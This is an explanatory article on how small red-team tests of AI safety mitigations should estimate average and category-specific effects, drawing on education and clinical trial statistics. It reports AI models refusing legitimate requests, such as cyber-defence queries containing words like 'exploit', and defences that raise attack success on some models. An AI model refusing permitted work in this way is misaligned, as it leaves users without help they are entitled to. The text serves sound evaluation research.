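# Average or category-specific estimates: what a small red-team test of an AI safety mitigation should report

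## What a red-team test of a safety mitigation estimates

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking it to find where it fails. In a red-team test of a language model, people or automated programs send prompts meant to draw out harmful output, such as the script for a phone scam. A judge, who may be a person or another program, then decides whether each response counts as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts that draw a harmful response. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe how red-teaming began as a way to collect examples of failure, and how developers now also use it to measure whether a mitigation works. A mitigation is a change meant to make the system safer, such as a safety prompt, an input filter or further training.

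A team usually runs a red-team test to decide whether to switch a mitigation on for every prompt, for none, or only for some kinds. It has a few hundred judged responses, some from the system with the mitigation and some from the system without. Commercial developers already make selective choices. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Requests flagged by a classifier go to a less capable model. Whether a small test can support such a choice depends on which quantity it estimates and how accurately.

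### Effects on the whole mix, on a category and on one prompt

Suppose a team expects 50% of the attacks on its system to concern fraud, 30% self-harm and 20% hacking. These proportions are the target mix. The rates below are invented and represent the true rates, which a real team would never see.

| Kind of prompt | Share of mix | Attack success without mitigation | Attack success with mitigation | Effect (percentage points) |
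|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50% | 40% | 26% | 14 |
| Self-harm | 30% | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| Hacking | 20% | 30% | 27% | 3 |
| Whole mix | 100% | 32% | 22% | 10 |

A category effect is the fall in attack success rate within one kind of prompt, such as 14 points for fraud or 3 for hacking. The average effect is the fall over the whole target mix, here 10 points, and it depends on the mix as much as on the mitigation. If hacking made up 80% of the attacks, and fraud and self-harm 10% each, the same mitigation would have an average effect of 4.6 points.

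Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. They define that probability, called the estimand, by a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. An estimate for a single category needs to be defined as carefully as one for the whole mix. When they inspected ten published "harmful" prompts about political activities, one clearly violated the policy it was supposed to breach, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. A category effect computed from prompts like these would have little to do with harm.

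The effect on a single prompt is harder to measure, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. A mitigation changes the prompt's probability of success per attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) illustrates the effect of repetition. Its experiment put 50 unaltered harmful requests to a model 100 times each and counted a request as successful if any of the 100 answers was. For the same answers, the success rate was 100% according to a judge that looked only for standard refusal phrases, 80% and 50% according to two other judges, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

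A mitigation can therefore look strong or useless depending on how many attempts the test allows. For example, a mitigation might halve a prompt's success rate per attempt from 2% to 1%. Over 392 attempts, the number used in one experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the chance of at least one success would fall only from almost 100% to 98%. The figures from here on assume one attempt per prompt.

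### Random assignment and the standard error

Measuring a mitigation's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it. Tipton and Mamakos (2023), in *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects*, set out the standard reasoning for trials in fields such as medicine and education. Each unit, such as a pupil, has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the experimenter observes only one. If chance alone decides who gets the treatment, the two groups differ only by chance at the start. The difference between their mean outcomes is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect in the sample, meaning it would equal that effect on average over many repetitions.

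Applying their paper's reasoning about pupils to AI means replacing pupils with prompts or attackers. Random assignment matters here for the same reason, because if testers save their best attacks for the protected system, the comparison measures differences in the attacks as well as the effect of the mitigation. Prompts have one advantage over pupils, which is that a program can send the same prompt to both versions of a model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this pairing because it improves precision without requiring more data. Some prompts are harder to resist than others in both versions, and comparing the versions on each prompt removes that shared variation. Pairing works less well with human attackers, who can use what they learn from one version against the other, so it is safer to assign them to versions at random.

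Random assignment does not make the prompts representative of the target mix. Tipton and Mamakos separate bias caused by faulty assignment from bias caused by a sample that differs from the population. A red-team test that uses whatever prompts were available risks the second kind of bias.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that is due to chance in sampling. For a difference between two independent groups,

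SE² = s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of responses with and without the mitigation, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the outcome in each group. For a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose the team collects 300 responses in the proportions of the target mix, half with the mitigation and half without, using different prompts in the two halves. The standard error of the average effect is about 5 points. For hacking the team has 30 responses on each side, and the standard error is about 12 points, around an effect of 3.

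According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, a reported standard error of 5 points should be about 8 to 12.5 points.

A standard error also leaves out the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured attack success rate is, on average, the true rate times the share of harmful responses the judge catches, plus the rate of harmless responses times the share of them the judge wrongly flags. A judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones will therefore shrink a true effect of 10 points to 8, provided the two error rates are the same with and without the mitigation. If the error rates differ, the judge can make a mitigation with no effect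 appear to have one. In an example from the same paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A mitigation that changes the style of a model's answers could plausibly change the judge's error rates, and collecting more responses would not correct the resulting bias.

### Two ways to be wrong about a category

Suppose the team now wants the effect for hacking alone. It can use only the hacking responses, or it can apply the average over all 300 responses to hacking. Pooling means using one estimate, computed from all the data, for every category.

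The hacking estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the test it would centre on the true value of 3 points. But each repetition uses only 60 responses, so a few unusual answers can move the estimate to 15 points or minus 9. The average across categories is a biased estimate for hacking, because it centres on 10 points rather than 3. But it varies less because it uses five times as much data, so in a single test it may still be closer to the true value for hacking.

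Mean squared error puts both faults on one scale. It is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, and it splits exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The error is the difference between the estimate and its own long-run average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over repetitions gives the variance (the standard error squared) plus the squared bias. The cross term disappears because the first difference averages zero.

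For hacking, the average has a squared bias of 7² = 49 and a variance of about 25, giving an expected squared error of about 74. The category's own estimate is unbiased, but its variance of about 136 gives it a larger expected squared error. The average also has the smaller error for fraud (41 against 58) and self-harm (29 against 59). In this test, the team would therefore predict all three category effects better by ignoring the categories, even though the effects differ.

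If the mitigation instead backfires on hacking, raising the attack success rate from 30% to 40%, and nothing else changes, the average effect drops to 7.4 points and the true hacking effect is minus 10. The average's mean squared error for hacking rises to about 329, compared with about 150 for the category's own estimate, so pooling becomes much the worse choice.

The team does not know which of these situations it is in. It can estimate the variance from the data, but the bias depends on how far the true category effects lie from their average, and a small test estimates that spread poorly for the same reason it estimates the category effects poorly. Tipton and Mamakos work out when the average is more accurate than predictions tailored to each unit in ordinary randomized trials. A similar calculation gives a break-even sample size, the number of tests at which the average and the category-specific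 estimates are equally accurate.

### Estimating, predicting and choosing

Much of the disagreement over averages and subgroups comes from confusing three different goals. The oldest is to estimate the overall effect, and ordinary trials are designed for this, with samples large enough to detect an average effect. Tipton and Mamakos point out that readers then use the results to predict what will happen in a particular school or for a particular kind of patient. Prediction is a separate goal, judged by prediction error. The third goal is to choose what to deploy, which also depends on costs and values that an effect estimate doesn't include.

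Chouldechova and colleagues draw a related distinction between three kinds of claim. It is a descriptive claim that one version of a system had a lower attack success rate in a given test. It is an inferential claim that this version would have a lower rate over the whole distribution of attacks, and this needs statistics. It is an evaluative claim that this version is safer, which also needs an argument that the rate captures what people mean by safety.

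*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines much of this vocabulary. A treatment effect is the difference between a unit's outcome with the treatment and its outcome without it, and it may be positive, negative or null. The average treatment effect is the expected difference in outcome between treating everyone in a population and treating no one. Researchers should fix the estimand, including the population, the comparison and the outcome, before they collect data. Otherwise they can switch to a different quantity after seeing the results.

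The guidelines cover trials that randomize people to work with or without AI, so their advice applies to red-team tests only by analogy. They treat red-teaming separately, as a search for worst cases that does not show what a typical user would encounter. An attack success rate of 22% on hostile prompts does not directly measure how often ordinary conversations turn out badly.

Their warning about averages still applies, because an average effect can be close to zero when some subgroups gain a great deal and others lose as much. A mitigation that lowers attack success by 20 points on half of the prompts and raises it by 20 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Real mitigations sometimes backfire. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences on six older open models. A defence called PriorityGoal, which instructs the model to put safety first,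 cut the acceptance of unsafe requests from 18% to 7.5% on a DeepSeek model and raised it from 7.5% to about 26% on a Llama model. These subgroups are models rather than kinds of prompt, but averaging over them would also have hidden the reversal.

The remedy in the guidelines is to name the subgroups in advance and to plan a sample large enough to compare them. Testing whether an effect differs between groups takes roughly four times the sample needed to test the effect itself. If a test is split into two equal halves, the effect estimated in each half has twice the variance of the overall effect. The variance of the difference between the halves is the sum of those two variances, or four times the variance of the overall effect. Few teams with 300 responses can collect another 900. The guidelines also list underpowered subgroup comparisons as a threat, because a failure to find a difference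 gives the reader almost no information.

### What the mitigation costs

An effect above zero does not by itself justify deploying a mitigation, because mitigations also have side effects, most commonly the refusal of harmless requests. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a defence called Self-Defend reduced a Gemma model's acceptance of unsafe requests from 11% to zero. The same defence could also make the model refuse more than half of a set of safe prompts that sounded risky. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that three models refused 12.2% of 2,390 legitimate requests from a cyber-defence competition, and 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload". By contrast, the filtering system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of queries in a trial on live traffic.

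Extra refusals of harmless requests determine how large an effect a mitigation must have to be worth using. Suppose a category receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and the mitigation refuses an extra 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 500. If the team considers one harmful response as bad as 100 needless refusals, the mitigation must stop at least 5 of the 100 attacks from succeeding, so the threshold for the category effect is 5 percentage points. The threshold would fall to half a point if the extra refusals were 0.05%, and would exceed 100 points, which no mitigation could reach, if they were 12.2%.

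The threshold also depends on the stakes. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and expected many false positives, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. By September, Anthropic counted biology among the categories with few false positives.

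A threshold above zero is another reason the estimate with the lower mean squared error may not lead to the best choice. If the threshold is 5 points for every category in the original table, the mitigation is worth having for fraud and self-harm but not for hacking, where its effect is 3 points. The estimated average would be above 5 in about 84% of repeated tests, and a team relying on it would then wrongly deploy the mitigation for hacking. That would be a small mistake, since 3 points is not far below 5. The hacking estimate has almost twice the mean squared error, but it would lead to the right choice about 57% of the time. For self-harm, the average does better, leading to the right choice about 84% of the time, compared with only about 65% for the category's own estimate.

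## Predicting a teaching programme's effect school by school

The comparison of errors for hacking prompts used invented rates. Tipton and Mamakos make the same comparison in general form, for trials in which researchers use measured features of each unit to predict how much that unit will benefit. Their paper concerns schools and social programmes rather than AI. It appeared in *Statistics and Public Policy* in 2025, and the formulas and figures here come from the 2023 preprint.

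### An average, a predictable part and a remainder

Statisticians call a feature a moderator if it predicts how large the effect will be. Last year's test score may predict this year's very well without being a moderator, because it may not predict which schools gain more from a new programme. A moderator also doesn't have to cause the difference in effects. For example, rural schools might gain more from new software only because their old textbooks were worse.

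In the model, the true effect on school i is

effectᵢ = Δ + d₁xᵢ₁ + … + dₚxᵢₚ + ηᵢ

Here Δ is the average effect, and the x's are the school's values on p moderators, in standard deviations from the average school. Each d is the change in the effect when its moderator rises by one standard deviation, and ηᵢ is the part of the school's effect that the moderators don't predict.

Suppose the average effect is 0.22, in standard deviations of school test scores, and the only moderator is poverty, with a slope of 0.15 per standard deviation of poverty. The model predicts an effect of 0.37 for a school one standard deviation poorer than average and 0.07 for a school one standard deviation richer. If the true effects have a standard deviation (T) of 0.25, poverty explains 0.15²/0.25², or 36%, of their variance, and the other 64% is unexplained.

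To estimate the slopes, a researcher fits one regression of test scores on the features in the schools that received the programme and another in the schools that did not. The predicted effect for a school is the difference between its two predicted scores. Averaged over all schools in the population, the mean squared error of this moderator model is

(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁)(1 + p) + (1 − R²)T²

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of schools with and without the programme, and R² is the share of the variance in effects that the moderators explain. The s² terms are the variances of test scores within each arm after the regression has accounted for the features, so they are smaller than the raw variances.

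The factor 1 + p counts the quantities the researcher has to estimate. With one moderator, the sampling error for a school x standard deviations from the mean is proportional to 1 + x². The 1 comes from uncertainty about the average effect, and the x² comes from uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further the school is from the mean. A school at the mean has a factor of 1, and a school two standard deviations away has a factor of 5. Since x² averages 1 across the population, each moderator adds 1 to the average factor.

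A researcher who predicts the average effect for every school has no slopes to estimate. The usual formula for the mean squared error is then

(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁) + T²

The s² terms are slightly larger here, because variation in effects that the model ignores ends up in the test scores of the treated schools. Apart from that, the moderator model adds p times the sampling variance of the average and removes R²T² from the variation in effects. It is the better predictor if

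R²T² > p × SE²

where SE is the standard error of the average effect. A larger trial reduces the right-hand side and leaves the left-hand side alone, so moderators that are useless in a small trial can become useful in a large one.

This condition differs from the usual practice of testing whether a moderator's slope is zero and dropping the moderator if the slope is not significant. Tipton and Mamakos stress that the simpler model can be wrong and still predict better, as it did for the three kinds of prompt. With a single moderator, the condition is met when the true slope is larger than its standard error. A slope just above that threshold would be significant at the 5% level in about 17% of trials, so most trials would drop a moderator that would slightly improve prediction.

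### How much the moderators of ASSISTments would have to explain

ASSISTments is an online platform that gives pupils immediate feedback on mathematics problems and lets teachers follow their progress. Researchers evaluated it in North Carolina, planning to sample 80 schools and give the platform to half of them. They expected an earlier test to explain 80% of the variation in school outcomes. Tipton and Mamakos use this design to ask when a school-specific prediction would be more accurate than the average.

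The answer depends on T, which nobody knew for ASSISTments. They took a range from Weiss and colleagues, who had estimated how much effects varied between sites in 16 earlier trials of education and training programmes. Those estimates ran from 0 to 0.35 standard deviations, with upper confidence limits as high as 0.49. Tipton and Mamakos therefore tried values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, and calculated the minimum share of the variation in effects that the moderators would have to explain:

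| Schools per arm | Moderators | Small variation (T = 0.10) | Moderate variation (T = 0.25) | Large variation (T = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 100% | 22% | 8% |
| 40 | 3 | 100% | 46% | 16% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 9% | 3% |
| 100 | 3 | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| 500 | 1 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 500 | 3 | 22% | 4% | 1% |

With 40 schools per arm and moderate variation, one moderator has to explain at least 22% of the variation in effects, and three together have to explain at least 46%. With 500 schools per arm, the minimum for one moderator falls to 2%. Trials that randomize whole schools are rarely that large, though trials that randomize individual pupils can be.

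These numbers follow from the simple condition. The earlier test leaves 20% of the variance in outcomes unexplained, so the squared standard error of the average is 0.2/40 + 0.2/40 = 0.01. Moderate variation means T² = 0.0625, so one moderator must explain about 0.01/0.0625, or 16%, of that variation, and three must explain 48%. If the variation is small, T² is itself 0.01, and even a single moderator that explained all of it would make the school-by-school predictions only as accurate as the average.

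The preprint's figures differ a little from these, partly because its calculation counts the extra variance in the treated schools and partly because it uses an unusual formula for sampling variance. For the average adjusted for p covariates, it gives s²(2 + p)/2n, where n is the number of schools per arm, instead of the usual 2s²/n. This is too small with one covariate and too large with three. Putting the usual formula into the full calculation changes the 22% to about 18% and the 46% to about 50%. It also reverses the result in the top left cell of the table. By the preprint's formulas, even a perfect moderator has a larger mean squared error there than the average, 0.020 against 0.018. With the usual formula, its error is slightly smaller, 0.0200 against 0.0203.

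The preprint also describes a trial with 20 units per arm in which one moderator would have to explain 34% of the variation in effects, and three would have to explain 68%. These percentages don't match the stated assumption that the variance of effects is 0.40 times the variance of outcomes. The preprint's formulas give 34% and 68% when the ratio is 0.20, but about 20% and 40% when it is 0.40. The direction of the result stays the same, but a planner should recompute the thresholds instead of copying them.

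The condition also fits the invented red-team test with fraud, self-harm and hacking prompts. Three categories count as two moderators, because two yes-or-no variables can identify all three. The category estimates should then have about three times the sampling variance of the average, or 75 squared percentage points instead of 25. Weighting the three errors calculated earlier (58, 59 and 136) by the target mix gives 74, close to that prediction. The average has a mean squared error of 44, the sum of its sampling variance (25) and the variance of the true category effects (19). The two approaches would break even at about 770 responses, and the team had 300.

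### The best available prediction can still be poor

Tipton and Mamakos point out that the average may be the most accurate prediction a small trial can offer and still be too inaccurate to act on. They set the average effect of ASSISTments at 0.22, which they give as the smallest effect that a trial of 80 schools could reliably detect. With moderate variation, the 90% prediction interval for a single school runs from −0.22 to 0.66, so a head teacher could not tell whether the platform would help or harm.

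Studying more schools barely narrows the prediction interval when the prediction for each school is the average effect. Going from 80 schools to 1,000 reduces the interval's width from 0.88 to 0.83, because most of that width comes from real variation between schools. If effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.25, about 19% of schools would do worse with the programme, however precisely researchers knew the average. A moderator that explained 80% of the variation would reduce the width to 0.60 with 80 schools and to 0.39 with 1,000. Tipton and Mamakos do not suggest that anyone has found such a moderator for ASSISTments.

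These intervals depend on a quantity that no ordinary trial can measure. The variance of the remainder is

s₀² + s₁² − 2ρs₀s₁

where ρ is the correlation between a school's result with the programme and its result without it, once the features are accounted for. Each school yields only one of the two results, so the data contain no information about ρ. Suppose both leftover variances are 0.2. If ρ is 1, the remainder is zero and the moderators explain everything. If ρ is 0.9 the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.2, and if ρ is 0.5 it has one of about 0.45. Unequal variances in the two arms would prove that some remainder exists. Equal ones prove nothing. Tipton and Mamakos recommend trying several values, which is honest but leaves the planner with several answers.

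Planners must therefore start with a guess about how much effects vary. In *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) propose imagining the whole distribution of effects first and deriving the average from it. They want a realistic guess for the average, but the method also gives a value for T.

Where a trial has many sites, researchers can check predictions more directly. In *Using the Results from Rigorous Multisite Evaluations to Inform Local Policy Decisions*, Orr, Olsen and colleagues (2019) leave out one site, predict its effect from the others, and repeat this for every site. They applied the method to evaluations of charter schools, classroom technology and the preschool programme Head Start, comparing predictions from the pooled average, subgroup estimates and models that use several moderators. They regard the resulting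 errors as lower bounds, because the excluded site had still volunteered for the study and was measured at about the same time as the rest. Even so, they found the errors large enough to concern anyone basing local policy on such trials.

Tipton and Mamakos compare the average only with ordinary regression, which may be easy to beat. Miratrix, Polskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials*, tested 18 methods on simulated data modelled on two real trials, one of a high-school careers programme and one of a programme for community-college students. They fitted several models to the real data, treated each model's predictions as the true effects, and measured how well every method recovered them from samples of 1,000 to 5,000 people.

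Ordinary regression with moderators was more accurate than the average in only 37% of the scenarios, and in only 3% when it included every pairwise interaction between features. But the best method, a version of Bayesian additive regression trees, was more accurate than the average in 97%. It adds together many small decision trees and restrains each one so that noise has less influence on the total. So the average was hard to beat partly because ordinary regression has no such restraint.

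I would not apply the 97% to a trial of 80 schools or a red-team test with 300 responses. The smallest simulated sample had 1,000 people, the 97% excludes scenarios in which effects did not vary, and Miratrix and colleagues assumed that the measured features explain all of the variation in effects. Even under those conditions, the best method's predictions accounted for only about 41% of the variance in true effects.

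### Testing in North Carolina and predicting for the country

All the formulas so far assume that the schools in the trial are a random sample of the schools that need predictions. The ASSISTments trial recruited only in North Carolina, and the goal was to learn about schools across the United States. Tipton and Mamakos work out what such a mismatch costs. With one moderator, the factor 1 + p, which equals 2 for a matching sample, becomes

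1 + (σ_B/σ_A)² + ((μ_B − μ_A)/σ_A)²

where μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of the moderator in the tested population, and μ_B and σ_B are those in the target population. If the two populations have the same mean but the tested schools vary only half as much, the factor is 1 + 4 = 5. The sampling error is then two and a half times as large, although the sample looks perfectly centred.

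The estimate of the average effect is less sensitive to this. Its sampling error stays the same, and it becomes biased only if the two populations differ in the mean of a moderator. A narrow sample from the middle of the target population can therefore estimate the average well but estimate very poorly how effects differ between schools.

For example, Tipton and Mamakos compared North Carolina's 536 eligible schools with 16,290 across the country on five features: the percentages of White, Hispanic and Black pupils, the percentage receiving free or cheaper lunches, and whether the school was rural. The state scored 0.95 on a standard index of similarity, nearly as close to the country as a random sample would be. But on the measure that matters for moderators, which combines differences in means and in spread, the distance was about 10, compared with 5 for matching populations. Most of the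 excess came from spread, because North Carolina's schools are more alike than the nation's. Tipton and Mamakos say this roughly doubles the mean squared error, but under their formula the increase applies only to the sampling part, where the factor rises from 6 to about 11.

Weighting can correct some of the mismatch. A researcher estimates how likely a school with given features is to be in North Carolina rather than elsewhere, and gives more weight to the kinds of school the state has too few of. This works only if every kind of school in the target population also exists in the tested population, and if schools with the same measured features would respond alike in both places. 98.3% of the nation's schools fell within the range that North Carolina covered.

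The drawback is that the estimate then depends heavily on a few schools. For ASSISTments, weighting increased the sampling variance by a factor of 1.42, about as much as if half the schools counted nearly five times as much as the other half. A trial in North Carolina would need 113 schools to match the accuracy of 80 drawn from the whole country.

Trials in some other states would be a far worse basis for prediction. In a separate exercise with elementary schools, Tipton and Mamakos imagined running a trial in each of 35 states and using each one to predict effects nationally. The variance penalty was between 1 and 2 for about half of the states, but it exceeded 10 for five of them. Some states were so unusual that a trial there could support predictions for less than 40% of the country's schools.

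Adding more features to the model is an alternative to weighting, but it involves the same trade-off between bias and variance. In *Finite-sample bias-variance tradeoff with variables related to trial participation*, Hamaya, Suzuki and Hara (2025) simulated medical trials in which ten variables influenced who took part. They estimated effects with a causal forest, a method that averages many decision trees, each dividing patients into groups with different effects. When the model already had two moderators, adding the ten variables improved predictions of individual effects once the trial had about 300 participants. With three moderators, this required about 1,500 participants. With five or ten moderators, predictions were better without the extra variables. Weighting lowered the error in most settings.

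### Why a varied sample helps

Contrary to ordinary practice, the mismatch formula can favour testing schools that vary more than the target schools. If the tested schools vary twice as much and have the same mean, the factor is 1.25, compared with 2 for a random sample. The factor falls because the researcher gets more accurate slopes from the same number of schools. Two points far apart fix the slope of a line better than two points close together, given the same amount of noise in each.

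Researchers planning to estimate an average often recruit similar schools, because this makes the estimate more precise. But a trial confined to urban schools, however large, can't show how effects differ in rural ones. Likewise, a red-team test written entirely in English would not show how well a mitigation works in other languages. On her website, Tipton calls generalization "as much a recruitment problem as it is an estimation problem".

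The advantage of extreme cases depends on the effect changing along a straight line. If a programme helps both very poor and very rich schools but does nothing for those in between, a trial that recruits only from the two ends will not detect this. Some schools from the middle are worth including as a check, even though they help little in estimating the slope.

### A prompt can face both versions

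Each school is in only one arm of the trial, whereas the same prompt can go to both versions of an AI system. This pairing improves precision and also provides the information about ρ that a school trial lacks.

A single run of each version is not enough, because the model's answers are partly random. If a prompt succeeds 40% of the time in both versions, one run of each will give different results 48% of the time, even though the mitigation has no effect on that prompt. Repeated runs let the team estimate this noise and account for it. Suppose a team runs each prompt 20 times per version, and typical success rates are 40% without the mitigation and 20% with it. Chance alone gives each prompt's estimated effect a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If the estimated effects have a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, the true effects have a standard deviation of about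 √(20² − 14²) ≈ 14 points. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) recommends separating real variation from estimation noise in this way for studies of people, where it is harder to do.

The team can then ask what share of the true variation lies between categories rather than among prompts of the same category. That share is the R² that Tipton and Mamakos had to assume for ASSISTments. If it is low, the category label is a weak moderator, and another feature, such as the attack technique, might predict the effect better. Predictions for untried attacks still depend on how many different prompts the test included and how varied they were, and rerunning the same prompts increases neither. Human attackers learn from each version they attack, so the team cannot rerun them like prompts and faces the same limit as with the schools.

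## Subgroups and baseline risk in clinical trials

A clinical trial's result for one group of patients, such as women or diabetics, can be a misleading guide to how much a patient in that group will benefit. A heart-attack trial from 1988 shows that this can happen even with thousands of patients.

### Aspirin and star signs

The ISIS-2 trial enrolled 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks at 417 hospitals. It tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. For each drug, patients had an even chance of getting it or a placebo. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, reported that 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin (9.4%) died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo tablets (11.8%). Aspirin cut the odds of death by 23%, with a standard error of 4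 percentage points.

The group then split the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to increase deaths by 9% (standard error 13 points) among patients born under Gemini or Libra, and to reduce them by 28% (standard error 5 points) among everyone else. The group published this result as a warning about subgroups.

The overall effect of aspirin was about 5.2 standard errors from zero. Each star sign contains roughly a twelfth of the patients, so its standard error is about 3.5 (√12) times as large, and the same true effect is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. If aspirin works equally well for everyone, each sign has about a 7% chance of showing harm, and the chance that at least one of the twelve does is about 56%.

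Choosing the subgroups after seeing the results makes a false finding more likely. The gap between patients born under Gemini or Libra and those born under the other ten signs is about three standard errors. If someone had named those two signs in advance, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 trial in 300. But the twelve signs form 66 possible pairs, so anyone looking for the worst pair is in effect running 66 tests.

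Results for two medical subgroups varied about as much as those for the star signs. Aspirin seemed not to reduce deaths among diabetics or among people who had already had a heart attack. A doctor might have believed either result, but the ISIS-2 group did not, because another trial had suggested the opposite pattern for diabetics, and aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks among patients who had already had one.

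By contrast, the group took one subgroup difference seriously. In its protocol, it had named the effect of treatment delay as the most important subsidiary analysis. Streptokinase cut the odds of death by 35% in patients who entered the trial within 4 hours of the first pain, by 16% at 5 to 12 hours and by 21% at 13 to 24 hours. Even with 17,187 patients, these estimates were too noisy to show a clear pattern. The group therefore combined six trials and found reductions of 31% within 3 hours and 14% after 6 hours.

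The group recommended giving more weight to the overall result than to an outlying subgroup's own data when little other evidence supports the subgroup's result. It also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. Giving streptokinase to patients it cannot help might cause one or two deaths per thousand, while withholding both drugs from patients they could help might lead to about 50.

### Why a difference takes more data than an average

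Researchers often test a treatment separately in each subgroup and conclude that it works only where the result is statistically significant. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide for social scientists, points out that a significant result in one subgroup but not in another does not show that the effects differ.

The mistake is easy to make. Suppose a treatment works equally well in both halves of a trial's patients, and the trial has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. The true average effect is then 2.8 standard errors from zero in the whole trial, but only about 2 in each half. Each half therefore has about a 51% chance of a significant result, and about half of such trials will find a significant effect in exactly one half.

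Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials with no true subgroup differences. Testing each subgroup separately wrongly suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of cases, depending mainly on whether the treatment worked overall. Testing the difference between subgroups directly did so in 5%, the expected rate.

The direct test has low power, however. The difference between two equal subgroups has four times the variance of the average effect, as the first section showed, so a difference as large as the average needs four times the sample to reach the same power. More generally, the sample must grow by a factor of

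4 × (average effect / difference)²

Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) assumes that a typical interaction is half as large as the average effect, which gives the factor of 16. The table applies the formula to an invented red-team test with two equal categories, in which a mitigation lowers the overall attack success rate from 32% to 22%.

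| Effects in the two categories (points) | Difference (points) | Sample relative to that for the average | Responses for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | 20 | 1 | 610 |
| 5 and 15 | 10 | 4 | 2,400 |
| 7.5 and 12.5 | 5 | 16 | 9,800 |
| 9 and 11 | 2 | 100 | 61,000 |

Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) found in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* that a trial with 80% power to detect an average effect has only 29% power to detect a difference in effect of the same size between subgroups. For a difference half that size, Gelman puts the power at 10%. The few estimates of this smaller difference that reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate can be significant.

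The factor of 16 depends on Gelman's assumption about the size of the interaction, which several readers disputed. In a second post on the same claim, Gelman (2023) called the assumption a reasonable default and accepted that some interactions are much larger. If a treatment does nothing in one group and has an effect of 40 in the other, estimating the difference requires no extra data, but there would be little reason to care about the average effect.

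### Predicting takes less data than detecting

Gelman's figure concerns statistical power. A team that only wants the most accurate prediction for a category can benefit from separate estimates much sooner. Harrell (2019), in *The Burden of Demonstrating HTE* (heterogeneity of treatment effect), works through an example with blood pressure. Half of the n patients are women, blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, and the treatment's effect differs between women and men by δ. For predicting the effect in women, the mean squared errors are

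women's own estimate: 800/n

overall estimate: 400/n + δ²/4

The women's estimate uses half the data, so it has twice the variance of the overall estimate. The overall estimate is, on average, halfway between the effects in men and women, so its bias for women is δ/2. The women's estimate is more accurate if δ is greater than 40/√n, which is 4 mmHg in a trial of 100 patients and 1 mmHg in a trial of 1,600. The threshold is higher for a smaller subgroup. If women made up 10% of a trial of 100, δ would have to exceed 6.7 mmHg.

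With equal groups, 40/√n is also the standard error of the difference between the sexes. Separate estimates therefore predict better when the true difference is larger than this standard error, which is the same condition that Tipton and Mamakos's formula gives for a single moderator. Detecting the difference with 80% power requires it to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which takes almost eight times as much data as reaching the point where separate estimates predict better. For categories with effects of 7.5 and 12.5 points, separate estimates start to predict better at about 1,250 responses, but detecting the difference takes 9,800. A team with 3,000 responses would do better with separate estimates, although it would probably fail to show that the categories differ.

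If the effects don't differ, using the women's own estimate instead of the pooled one doubles the mean squared error. Harrell argues that researchers should assume no difference by default, because there is little evidence of clinically important differences and some of the people who claim to find them have careers and grants at stake. Harrell recommends a form of partial pooling rather than a choice between the two estimates.

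A later review is more favourable to individual predictions. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, examined 65 reports that used several patient characteristics at once to predict treatment effects. They judged that 24 had found credible and clinically important differences.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a difference. Harrell counts an interaction only on a scale, such as the odds ratio, where a treatment could work and still have the same effect on everyone. Selby and colleagues also count differences in percentage points. In 13 of the 23 analyses that reported effects varying with patients' baseline risk, the variation appeared in percentage points but not in ratios.

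### Percentage points and ratios

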